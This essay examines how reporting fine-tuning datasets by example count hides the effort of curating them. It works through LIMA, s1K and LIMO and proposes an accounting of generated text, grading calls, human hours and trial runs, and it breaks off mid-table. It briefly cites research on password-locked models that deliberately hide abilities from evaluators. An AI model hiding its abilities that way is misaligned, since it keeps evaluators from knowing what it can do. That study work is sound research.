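# Accounting for Curation Effort When Small Fine-Tuning Datasets Are Reported by Example Count

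## What an example count is taken to show

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a comparatively small set of texts to make it better at a particular task. Researchers who publish a fine-tuning result usually report the size of that set as an example count, the number of training examples in its final version. Since 2023, several well-known papers have reported large gains from about a thousand examples, and readers often conclude that bringing out the abilities in question took almost no effort. Whether they are right depends on how much work it took to arrive at those examples, which the count does not show.

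### Pretraining, fine-tuning and elicitation

A language model gets most of its training in a stage called pretraining. The developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage, but it is an unreliable assistant. It may well answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

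Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training with the same procedure but different text. Each example pairs a prompt with a response the developer wants, and training makes that response more probable. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 pairs, about 750,000 tokens in all. In one pair, the prompt is a request for an email inviting friends to a new book club, and the response is the email, with blanks for the name and date. In another, the prompt is a request for an interesting fact about geography, and the response is about Bhutan, which has no traffic lights, and Bir Tawil, a patch of desert that neither Egypt nor Sudan claims. In work on mathematical reasoning, an example is usually longer and consists of a problem, a reasoning trace (the working a model writes out before its answer) and the answer.

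Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it is thought to have already, by prompting, fine-tuning or other means. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between having an ability and showing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply what is being tested. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not contain a French–English dictionary.

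The same problem is harder with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits structure already in the model from fine-tuning that teaches the model structure it lacked. The two can look alike from outside, since both can start from the same poor score and end with a better one.

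### The superficial alignment hypothesis

LIMA is the usual starting point for the claim that fine-tuning mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. Zhou and colleagues' version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for the later tuning, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the base model can already write the book-club email, along with many other things that might follow such a request, and tuning teaches it to pick the helpful reply. They concluded that if alignment is largely about learning style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

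The experiment supported the corollary. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They tended to prefer LIMA to a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples, and in 43% of cases they rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better. The paper presents this as strong support for the hypothesis.

A smaller experiment in the same paper illustrates this reasoning. LIMA's training set contained no multi-turn conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the conversation within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They inferred that the ability to converse came from pretraining and that limited supervision had invoked it. This inference has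 some independent support, since the model trained without dialogues could already converse to some extent. In many later cases, the inference depends more heavily on the small example count.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, call this way of arguing the "data view": adaptation must be superficial, because a few data points achieve it. They cite LIMA and two papers on mathematical reasoning, s1 and LIMO, among its sources. They also complain that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats" precisely, which left critics free to read the hypothesis as promising that performance levels off almost at once, and then to show that on many tasks it does not. (Their own remedy measures the length in bits of the shortest program that adapts the model.)

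### From "few" to "cheap" and to "little added"

Written out in full, the popular inference runs like this:

1. Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples produced the ability.
2. A thousand examples is very few, compared with pretraining or with earlier fine-tuning sets.
3. So few examples can have added only a little to the model.
4. The ability was therefore in the model already, and fine-tuning brought it out.
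5. Since so few examples were enough, bringing it out is cheap.

LIMA's corollary is that if a model already has an ability, a few examples should be enough. People often infer the reverse, that if a few examples were enough, the model already had the ability. This inference depends on the assumption that a few examples would not have been enough if the ability had been missing. That assumption may often be true, but it concerns what the examples contain, and it equates having few examples with adding little.

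Training examples vary in how much information they contain. Greenblatt and colleagues' dictionary would add only one to the example count if it were pasted into a single example. A worked solution to an olympiad problem contains much more than a polite email, and if a stronger model wrote the solution, it also carries some of that model's problem-solving. Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show how a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind a whole dataset. None of this proves that the thousand examples in any given paper taught the model something new, but it does mean that one has to look at the examples, not just count them, to find out.

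A second, separate mistake is to infer from a small number of examples that the dataset took little effort to produce. A safe's four-digit code is short and adds nothing to what is in the safe, but finding it by trial may take ten thousand attempts. An ability could likewise be entirely present in the model and still take a lot of effort to bring out, if most sets of a thousand examples fail and somebody has to search for one that works. A dataset that takes no effort to obtain, on the other hand, may teach a model a great deal. Whether an ability was latent and how much effort it took to bring out are therefore separate questions, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

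Zhou and colleagues did not make the second mistake. They wrote in their discussion that the main limitation of the approach is the mental effort of constructing such examples, which is "significant and difficult to scale up". This limitation is repeated much less often than the number 1,000.

### The count as a yardstick

By 2025 the example count had become a scale on which papers ranked models. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, a set they named s1K, and called the result, s1-32B, "the most sample-efficient reasoning model". One of their charts plots accuracy on a mathematics benchmark against the number of examples, with the corner for high accuracy and few examples marked "Most sample-efficient". Their main results table has a column headed "# ex.", which the caption explains as the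 number of examples used for reasoning fine-tuning. Some of its rows, with the scores on two mathematics tests:

| Model | "# ex." | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | ≫800K | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| r1-distill | 800K | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17K | 63.3 | 93.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17K | 43.3 | 82.4 |
| s1-32B | 1K | 56.7 | 93.0 |

Dividing each score by its example count is a poor way to compare the rows. Bespoke-32B and Sky-T1 have the same count but differ by 20 points on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, so scores depend heavily on something other than the number of examples. The r1 entry is for a different kind of training, reinforcement learning in several stages. Only part of s1-32B's score comes from its thousand examples. Muennighoff and colleagues started from a model that its makers had already tuned to follow instructions, and that model scored 26.7%.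 Fine-tuning on s1K raised the score to 50.0%. The last 6.7 points came from making the model think for longer at run time by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

The paper also reports that fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about seven processor-hours. This figure is honestly reported, but it covers only the final training run. The paper explains that its authors could have trained on the larger collection from which they filtered s1K, but wanted "the simplest approach with minimal resources". Every question in the larger collection already had a reasoning trace by then, so filtering made the final run smaller but did not reduce the resources used to produce the traces.

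Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, also measured data by example count and went further. Their model reached 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after training on 817 examples, and they stress in the abstract that this took "1% of the training data" that earlier approaches required. Both sides of that ratio are final example counts. From it they drew both of the conclusions above. They argue that reasoning ability is already latent in pretrained models, which need only a few well-made demonstrations to get over an "elicitation threshold". They also describe reinforcement learning as a "resource-intensive search process" and their own method as "resource-efficient direct construction". Yet several models had filtered a far larger collection to select the 817 problems, which is also a search, but one that took place before training and is not reflected in the example count.

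### Why assessors need a limit on effort

Accounting for fine-tuning effort matters for assessing what models can do, especially what dangerous things they can do, as well as for comparing papers fairly. A prompt alone often fails to bring out what a model can do, so assessors want to fine-tune as well. But if any amount of fine-tuning counts as revealing an ability, they can credit almost any ability to almost any model. A model trained on enough virology will do better on a virology test, but it would be odd to report that the original model already had the knowledge. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that tuning a model differs only in degree from training it further. So assessors have to set a limit somewhere on how much effort they allow.

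Researchers have often used the amount of fine-tuning data to distinguish eliciting a latent capability from adding a new one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if fine-tuning on "a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training" can make it perform the task. The definition also allows any other technique that harnesses latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities", which assumes the distinction that the data limit was supposed to supply. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) sets the same condition, that the fine-tuning set must be far smaller than the pretraining set (|D_FT| ≪ |D_PT|). This limit is very loose. Ye and colleagues put the training data of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, at 1.8 trillion tokens, and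 one percent of that is 18 billion tokens, about 24,000 times the size of LIMA's training set.

A count of a thousand looks like a much tighter limit, which is a good part of its appeal. Greenblatt and colleagues, who deliberately hid abilities in models and then tried to recover them, also measured success by the number of demonstrations needed. The measure is sound in their case because they knew the abilities were there, but an assessor with an ordinary model does not know this. Two teams using 1,000 examples each could reach opposite verdicts on the same model if one took the first thousand it found and the other chose its thousand with the help of strong models and several weeks of expert time.

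Fine-tuning effort can also be measured in units other than examples. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the fine-tuning compute budget as a proxy for how hard an ability is to elicit, and treat success with very little computation, relative to the original training, as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. METR's *autonomy evals guide*, from an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, sets the limit in labour, as the level of elicitation that an experienced small team can hopefully reach within a month. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with minimal data and computation, whereas a capability that must be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. The choice of unit therefore matters to an assessor who advises on releasing a model's weights. The assessor needs to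 know which case applies and who has the resources to do the work, but may have little more to go on than a paper's example count.

The example count omits the candidate pool from which the authors chose the final examples. It also omits the calls to other models to write reasoning traces, attempt the problems and grade the attempts, and the hours that people spent writing, editing and choosing examples. Finally, it omits the trial runs, in which the authors trained on an earlier version of the set, saw where the model did badly and changed the examples.

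## Deciding what to count and in which unit

Two people can correctly add up the curation effort for the same dataset and still reach very different totals because they included different things. Anyone preparing an account should therefore decide what to include, and which unit to use for each part, before looking up any figures. Deciding afterwards makes it too easy to leave out whatever turns out to be large or hard to find.

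*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) shows how much the choice of what to count matters. It adds up the carbon emissions from building Olmo 3, a family of open language models. The final training runs emitted 647 tonnes. Development, which consisted of trial runs, failed runs and ablations (experiments that change one ingredient to see what it contributes), emitted 2,757 tonnes. Generating synthetic training data added 675 tonnes, and manufacturing the hardware added 172. The final runs account for 19% of emissions from training and development alone, and 15% when data generation and hardware are included.

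The base of a percentage is also easy to lose track of. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) found that developing an earlier series of models emitted 159 tonnes, while the final runs emitted 312. Development therefore emitted about half as much as the final runs, or about a third of the combined total. The 2026 paper quotes this result as about 50% of total compute and compares it with 82% for Olmo 3, which makes the increase look smaller than it was.

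### The six lines

The work that an example count omits fills five lines of the account, and final training makes a sixth. In roughly the order in which the work happens, they are:

1. **Candidate pool.** Its size, with the source of each part.
2. **Generated text.** Everything that models wrote for the dataset, such as reasoning traces, answers and rewritten questions, including what the team threw away.
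3. **Grading passes.** All the model calls that attempt, score or classify candidates. If two models attempt each question and a third marks each attempt separately, every question costs four calls.
4. **Human hours.** Time spent writing, editing, reading and choosing examples, and designing the filters.
5. **Trial and ablation runs.** Every training run other than the final one. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, mention preliminary experiments showing that LIMA generally did better when answers first acknowledged the question.
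6. **Final training.** The run that produced the published model.

The account should keep all six lines, even if one is empty, and distinguish zero from unknown. A team that used no model to grade its candidates can enter zero, but a reader reconstructing someone else's project who finds nothing about working hours has to enter "unknown".

It is not always clear which work to count. The European Commission (2025) had to settle similar questions in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, because the EU's AI Act attaches legal consequences to the amount of computation used to make a model. Under its rule for synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100, since it took 100 to get those 10. The developer does not have to count purely diagnostic work, such as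 evaluating the model.

By the same reasoning, a curation account should include grading used to choose which examples to keep, but not tests of the finished model. A test of a trial model counts as curation, and belongs on the fifth line, if the team changed the dataset because of the result.

### One factor out of three

The idea of a full account is older than the fashion for thousand-example datasets. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, proposed that researchers publish a "price tag" with their results, and summed up the cost of a machine learning result R in a short formula:

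Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

E is the compute needed to process one example, which depends mostly on the size of the model and the length of the example. D is the number of examples in the training set. H is the number of times the team trained a model on the way to the result. The total compute is proportional to each of the three.

An example count gives the size of the dataset (D) but omits the compute needed to process each example (E) and the number of training experiments (H). Two teams can both report 1,000 examples even if one trained a single model and the other trained fifty before settling on one, using fifty times the compute. Schwartz and colleagues observed that researchers often underreport H. They cited a group at Google that trained more than 12,800 networks in a single search for a better design.

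More recent measurements suggest that H matters even more in the later stages of training. In every post-training stage of Olmo 3 (the stages after pretraining, including fine-tuning), development took more than 91% of the processor-hours. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to report at least how many times more compute development took than the final training run. Olmo 3 is a far larger project than s1K or LIMA, so its multiplier may not apply to them. But a multiplier takes only one line to report, and without it readers cannot tell whether development took about as much compute as the final run or 50 times as much.

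Schwartz and colleagues call the formula a simplification. It ignores the number of passes that training makes through the data, and it treats all experiments as equally expensive. For a curated dataset it has a more serious gap, because it takes the dataset as given: D enters as a size, and nothing in the formula covers the cost of finding those particular examples. Two extra terms fill most of the gap:

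Machine cost ≈ G·g + J·j + Σ Eᵢ·Dᵢ·nᵢ

Here G is the number of responses that models generated for the dataset, and g is the average computation used per response. J is the number of grading calls, and j is the average computation used per call. The sum covers all training runs, including the final one, and nᵢ is the number of passes that run i made through its Dᵢ examples. The example count in a paper's title is the value of D for the final run. The formula excludes human hours because nobody has a defensible rate for converting them into computation.

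Even for computation, a single total may be less useful than its parts. *HyperMixer* (2022), which proposes a less compute-intensive alternative to the standard language model architecture, set out to follow the Green AI proposal but found a single figure "often ambiguous". It therefore considered separately the computation per example (E), the dataset size (D) and the number of hyperparameter experiments (H). Curation effort should be itemized for the same reason, since a reader with plenty of computing power but no expert annotators needs to know which of the two a project used.

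### First-time cost or repeat cost

First-time effort is the work it took to produce the dataset and the result for the first time, including discarded work. Repeat effort is the work someone else must do to reproduce the result once the dataset or the recipe is available. The two can differ enormously, and each is the right figure for some purposes.

The case for first-time cost is that it describes the position of a team that wants to bring out a new ability and has no dataset to download. It is also what people have in mind, if only vaguely, when they say that an ability took almost no effort to unlock. The case for repeat cost is that later users have less work to do. Muennighoff and colleagues published s1K, so anyone can now skip the first five lines and go straight to the final run. It would be strange to count the original search again for each of those users. Schwartz and colleagues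 praised the public release of trained models for the same reason, since it saves others from having to retrain them.

The effort needed to repeat the work also depends on what the first team released. Someone who has only the recipe must still generate 100 samples to keep 10, but can skip the experiments that failed. The European Commission uses nearly the same boundary. It counts discarded samples but excludes exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation, reasoning that these improve the model only through lessons people learnt. That suits a rule about what went into a particular model, but using it to measure effort would leave out most of the trial and error.

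It is unclear how much followers save in practice. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. If followers can learn from the leaders what works, they should need fewer experiments, and final runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai hardly does, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so knowing what the leaders achieved has not spared them the trial and error.

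These companies build whole models from partial information about their rivals. A published set of a thousand examples is much easier to copy, and copying it probably saves much more.

A sensible default is to give first-time cost as the main figure, since the example count invites claims about it, and to put repeat cost beside it with a note on whether it assumes the data or only the recipe. (What a low repeat cost implies about the model's abilities is a separate question.)

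### Work done by others

Both LIMA and s1K draw on work that their authors neither did nor paid for. Zhou and colleagues built LIMA's Stack Exchange examples from the highest-scoring questions in each community and the top answer to each, if it scored at least 10. Thousands of users had therefore done a first round of quality control, as moderators had for the wikiHow articles. Reddit votes were less useful because voters there tend to favor jokes, so the LIMA team had to pick examples by hand from the most upvoted posts. The s1K team took more than half of its candidate pool from NuminaMATH, an existing collection of mathematics problems, and all its reasoning traces from a Gemini model that Google had paid to train.

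One argument for putting a price on all this is that the voters' judgement was real work, and a team whose subject or language has no busy forum would have to pay for it. If that team relied on an account that showed almost no cost for LIMA's community examples, it would badly underestimate its own budget. The argument is stronger for a teacher model, whose outputs serve as training examples for another model, because a team without access to such a teacher could not repeat the work at anything close to the published price.

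The objections to counting this earlier work are mostly practical. Nobody knows how many hours the voters spent, and they would have voted anyway. There is also no natural place to stop, since the teacher model learnt from text that other people wrote, and others had taught those writers. Counting all of a large model's training towards a thousand examples would dwarf every other entry, so all datasets made with the same teacher would appear to have taken about the same effort, however carefully their makers chose the examples. When developers train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation, the European Commission lets them leave out the computation that trained the parent model. They can also leave out the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it from other public text.

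The proposed default is to count what the project spent, and to name what it inherited without estimating what that took to produce. Calls to a teacher model therefore count, because the project made them, while the teacher's own training appears only by name. The names have to be specific, such as "Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10" rather than "public web data", so that a team can check whether its own field has anything comparable.

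Teams must also decide how to report costs that several projects share. The reasoning and instruction-following versions of Olmo 3 share a base model and one fine-tuning stage. Charging the full shared cost to each version would count it twice in any combined total. Splitting it equally avoids this, but every share changes when a third version appears. Morrison and colleagues gave the shared base model its own row, and Denain and Wu likewise counted a base model only once where a company had released both the base and a fine-tuned version. A team that draws three datasets from one candidate pool can similarly report the pool once, in full, and list the datasets drawn from it.

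Earlier work by the same team is harder to classify. One workable test is to count it as inherited if the team would have spent the money or time without this project. A team could abuse this test by describing most of its curation as earlier work, but it would still have to name that work, so readers could judge whether the description was fair.

### Choosing the unit

The example count is a poor measure even of the size of a dataset. LIMA and s1K both have 1,000 examples, but s1K contains about six times as much text:

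| | LIMA | s1K |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens | about 750,000 | 4.7 million |
| Tokens per example | about 750 | about 4,700 |
| Parameters of the model trained | 65 billion | 32 billion |
| Passes through the data | 15 | 5 |
| FLOPs in final training (estimate) | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The two teams used different tokenizers, which affects the comparison a little but cannot explain a sixfold gap. Example length varies just as much within a dataset. LIMA's 200 wikiHow articles make up a fifth of its examples but nearly half of its tokens.

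The last row uses a standard approximation, six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token in each pass. By that measure the two final runs cost almost the same, because LIMA's model was twice as large and went through its data three times as often. So examples make the two datasets look equal, tokens make them look very different, and FLOPs make their final runs look equal again, for reasons that have nothing to do with the example count. (Zhou and colleagues then chose, by hand, a version of the model saved between the 5th and the 10th pass. Somebody repeating the work could stop after ten and save a third.)

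Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting FLOPs. They rejected carbon emissions because these depend on the local electricity supply. They also rejected electricity use and running time because both depend on the hardware. FLOPs allow fair comparison between laboratories and years. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which considers computation as a basis for regulation, adds that developers can calculate it before deploying a model and that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the processors, can verify it.

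But the calculation requires the model's size, which companies that sell access to a model often keep secret. So the best available record for generated text and grading passes is usually the number of tokens and the exact name of the model. The name matters because a token from a large model takes more compute to produce than one from a small model.

Accelerator-hours measure how long a project occupied its specialised processors. They are easy to read from a log, but they are a loose guide to how much work the processors did. At full speed, Nvidia H100s could have performed about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in the seven processor-hours of the final s1K run. The estimate in the table is 18% of that, which is normal. Denain and Wu assume between 15% and 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and less for reinforcement learning. An entry in accelerator-hours should always name the chip,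 because hours on different chips cannot be meaningfully added together. Morrison and colleagues used about 4.9 million processor-hours on AMD chips to generate data for Olmo 3, and counted them separately from the hours on Nvidia chips because the two are not comparable.

An account that reports person-hours should likewise state what skill the work required, because people who can check an olympiad proof are much harder to find than people who can spot a badly formatted page.

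Money is the only one of these units that can combine all six lines, and anyone planning a budget will want it, but figures in money go out of date quickly. Epoch AI (2025) reported that the price per token of running language models fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, so a bill from the start of that period could overstate the cost two years later by a factor of ten. Prices also vary at any one time. Denain and Wu assume between $1.50 and $3.00 for an hour on a processor similar to the H100, which puts the final s1K run between $10 and $21. If a company lets researchers use its model free of charge, the bill is zero however many tokens they generate.

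Physical quantities, such as token counts, stay useful longer than dollar totals. A reader who knows the number of tokens and the name of the model can look up the price on any date and work out the cost. Recovering the number of tokens from a dollar total requires knowing what the team paid per token.

Estimates in any of these units can be approximate. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% error margin if developers document their assumptions. That level of accuracy is enough for a curation account, where the usual mistake is to leave out an entire line item.

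For most projects, this suggests recording the candidate pool in items and tokens, and generated text and grading passes in tokens with the name of each model. Human work would be recorded in person-hours with the skill required. Training runs would be recorded in accelerator-hours with the name of the chip, and also in FLOPs where the model's size is public. Any monetary figure should be calculated from these quantities and given with the date and prices used.

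## Counting the machine work done before training

A finished dataset shows very little of the machine work behind it, but a detailed description of how a team built it often contains enough numbers to reconstruct that work. Muennighoff and colleagues describe s1K in enough detail for a reader to account for most of its machine work. Ye and colleagues give less detail about LIMO, and the total machine work for LIMO is uncertain by a factor of about 250.

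### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The candidate pool for s1K contained 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Muennighoff and colleagues took nearly all of them from existing datasets, then added 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability and 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms ask at job interviews. They sent every question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model, which returned a reasoning trace and an answer. Then they cut the pool in stages.

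| Stage | Questions left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to Gemini | 59,029 | |
| After dropping API errors | 54,116 | 4,913 |
| After format checks | 51,581 | 2,535 |
| After dropping questions that a Qwen model solved | 24,496 | 27,085 |
| After sampling by subject and trace length | 1,000 | 23,496 |

The stages differ greatly in how much computation they require. The API errors were failed requests to Gemini, and discarding them took no further work. The format checks searched the text for things like diagrams drawn in keyboard characters or references to missing images. Any computer can run these searches in minutes.

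The next stage, which tested difficulty, used nearly all the computation in filtering. Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempted each question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each attempt with a reference solution. If either Qwen model solved a question, the team dropped it as possibly too easy. The team was about to fine-tune the larger Qwen model.

For the last stage, Claude sorted the questions into subjects using the American Mathematical Society's classification. The team had already taken 384 questions straight from the pool of 51,581, because they came from datasets it considered good enough to need no more filtering. A script picked the other 616 by repeatedly choosing a subject at random and then a question within it, with a preference for long traces, until the set reached 1,000.

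### Traces generated and traces used

Traces in the pool averaged about 3,600 thinking tokens, so Gemini generated roughly 212 million thinking tokens (59,029 × 3,600). The final set contains 4.7 million tokens. Like most of the totals below, the 212 million is a calculation; the team did not report it. The total drops to 195 million if the failed requests returned no text, and it excludes the answers Gemini generated after each trace.

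By either figure, Gemini generated more than 40 tokens for every token in the final set. The ratio for questions is higher, at 59 to 1, because the selected examples are longer than average (about 4,700 tokens each).

Filtering came last, so it did not reduce the amount of generation. The s1 team's code repository, simplescaling (2025), lists the steps in order: collect the questions, generate the Gemini traces, run the Qwen models, add features such as the subject, and then filter.

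If the team had run the Qwen models first, it could have skipped generating Gemini traces for the 27,085 questions that one of them solved. At the average trace length, that would have saved 98 million tokens, or 46% of the total, though the real saving would probably have been smaller because easier questions tend to get shorter traces. The other traces were harder to avoid because the sampling script used trace length as a sign of difficulty, so it needed the traces before it could sample. The team also trained a comparison model on the full pool, which required all the traces regardless of the order.

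The s1K team reduced the amount of generation it needed by accepting wrong answers, because it wanted the examples to capture the process of reasoning. Claude graded only 53.6% of the answers in the dataset as correct. Requiring correct answers would have meant replacing or regenerating nearly half the set, which could take many attempts for the hardest questions.

Updating the dataset took less machine work than building it. In February 2025 the team released s1K-1.1, which has the same 1,000 questions with new traces from DeepSeek's r1 model. The resulting model is better than the original, according to simplescaling. Because the questions were already chosen, the new version needed 1,000 usable traces instead of 59,029.

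### Converting tokens into FLOPs

A model performs about two FLOPs per parameter for each token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much, because the procedure also has to work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter. This is where the factor of six in the standard training estimate comes from. Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion parameters, so the final run on s1K took about

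6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (4.7 × 10⁶) × 5 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs,

where the last factor is the number of passes through the data. (Rounding the model's size down to 32 billion gives the 4.5 × 10¹⁸ in the earlier comparison with LIMA.)

*Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) applies the two-FLOP rule to curation, estimating the compute used to produce two collections of synthetic mathematics text. It assumes 14 billion FLOPs per token for the 7-billion-parameter model that rewrote one of them. For the other, TinyGSM, it assumes 350 billion, which corresponds to a 175-billion-parameter generator. TinyGSM has 1.8 billion tokens, so generating it would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The paper omits the compute used to filter both datasets "for simplicity". The same omission for s1K would leave out hundreds of thousands of model calls.

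The two rules together show when generating text costs more than training on the part that survives:

G × P(teacher) > 3 × n × D × P(student)

G is the number of tokens the teacher generates, D the number of tokens in the final set, n the number of training passes, and P the number of parameters in each model. With five passes, training on one token takes as much compute as generating 15 tokens with a model of the same size. Gemini generated about 45 tokens for each one in s1K, so generation would take as much compute as training if the teacher were one third the size of the student, or just under 11 billion parameters.

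Google has not disclosed the size of the Gemini model, so we can only estimate a range for the compute used to generate the traces. If the model uses 10 billion parameters per token, the 212 million tokens took about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, slightly less than final training. If it uses 100 billion, they took 4.3 × 10¹⁹, or about nine times as much as final training. Some large models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and only that part counts here. Both sizes are assumptions, chosen to cover a plausible range, and the estimate scales in proportion to the number of parameters used per token.

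The estimates also omit the computation for attention to earlier tokens, which increases with the length of the text, so they are slightly low for long traces in both training and generation. Converting FLOPs into processor time introduces a larger error. Generation usually does less useful arithmetic per processor-hour than training, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can train on a whole trace at once.

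### Attempts, marks and subject labels

Two models attempting 51,581 questions made 103,162 attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues do not report how long the attempts were. The Qwen2.5 models are not reasoning models and usually write fairly short solutions, so 1,000 tokens is a reasonable assumption. The smaller model has 7.6 billion parameters, which gives

2 × (7.6 + 32.5) × 10⁹ × 51,581 × 1,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

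This is about 90% of the compute used for final training. The two would be equal if the attempts averaged 1,100 tokens, and at 500 tokens the attempts would use slightly less than half as much compute as final training. The larger model accounts for four fifths of the compute spent on attempts, since both models attempted every question. Running the smaller model first and sending only its failures to the larger one would have removed the same questions with less compute.

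The figure of 103,162 is a minimum. In the repository, the Qwen models run before any filtering, so they may have attempted the full pool, which would make 118,058 attempts. The selection procedure in the paper's appendix also checks some of Gemini's answers.

Marking the attempts may well have taken more computation than generating them. For each mark, Claude had to read the question, the reference solution and the attempt. If that came to 1,500 tokens per mark, Claude read about 155 million tokens, nearly three quarters of what Gemini wrote. Under the two-FLOP rule, reading a token takes as much computation as writing one. Anthropic has not disclosed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size either, but if it uses more than about 15 billion parameters per token, marking took more computation than the final training run. A team could avoid most of this computation by restricting its pool to questions with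 numerical answers, which a simple program can check. The s1 pool also contained proofs and questions from law and biology, so it needed a more flexible marker.

Labelling the questions by subject took at least another 24,496 calls to Claude, or 51,581 if it was done before the difficulty filter. These calls were short, since Claude only read a question and named its field. The team made at least 289,849 model calls to arrive at 1,000 examples: 59,029 for traces, 206,324 for attempting and marking the questions, and the rest for subject labels.

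Researchers who build small datasets often run a model over the whole pool of candidate examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, used a 32-billion-parameter model to label 100,000 mathematics problems with the skills each requires. This took about 200 GPU-hours on Nvidia A40s, and they note that s1 and LIMO required comparable computation.

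Zhang and colleagues also had the student model attempt all 100,000 problems to find out which skills it lacked, but their cost appendix covers only what they call the two main stages and gives no figure for that pass. Anyone reconstructing an account should therefore use the method section to list every point at which a model reads or writes something, even if the paper has a section on costs.

The same paper also shows why the account should name inherited text. Zhang and colleagues took all the traces in their pool from OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset with 3.2 million solutions to 306,000 problems, and kept one correct DeepSeek-R1 solution for each problem. Both they and the s1 team trained on 1,000 examples chosen from a large pool of traces, but their entry for generated traces is zero, while the s1 team's is about 200 million tokens.

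### The trial runs

The largest entry that can be estimated with any confidence is a training run that did not produce the published model. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on all 59,029 examples to find out what selection had achieved. That run took 394 H100-hours, compared with 7 for the headline model. They cite the difference as compute that selection saves, which is true for later users, but the team itself did both runs.

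If the full run also made five passes, it took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the processors ran at 15% of their full speed. That is close to the 18% for the headline run, so the assumption of five passes seems sound.

To test whether the selection rules mattered, the team trained three more models on other sets of 1,000 examples, one chosen at random, one for diversity alone, and one for trace length alone. The paper gives no processor-hours for these runs, but at about 7 each they would add about 21. An appendix also compares training with different limits on sequence length, and the team trained models to obey instructions about how long to think. The repository links to one of these models, which was trained on an older version of the dataset. The total number of runs is unknown, so H, the factor for training experiments in the *Green AI* formula, has only a lower limit.

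It is debatable how much of this belongs in a figure for curation. The full-pool run belongs on the fifth line, but nothing suggests that the team changed s1K because of it, and another team could build a similar dataset without it. It is best listed separately so that readers can leave it out. Trial runs that guide the choice of data can be expensive. *MetaCurate* (2026), which concerns data for coding agents, reports that testing just three candidate selection rules by training on the data each one selected took 110 hours on Nvidia B200 processors and cost about $659.

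The machine lines for s1K then look like this:

| Line | Quantity | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 59,029 questions, 205 of them newly collected | none |
| Generated text | 195–212 million thinking tokens from Gemini | 4 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Grading: attempts | at least 103,162, by two Qwen models | about 4 × 10¹⁸ |
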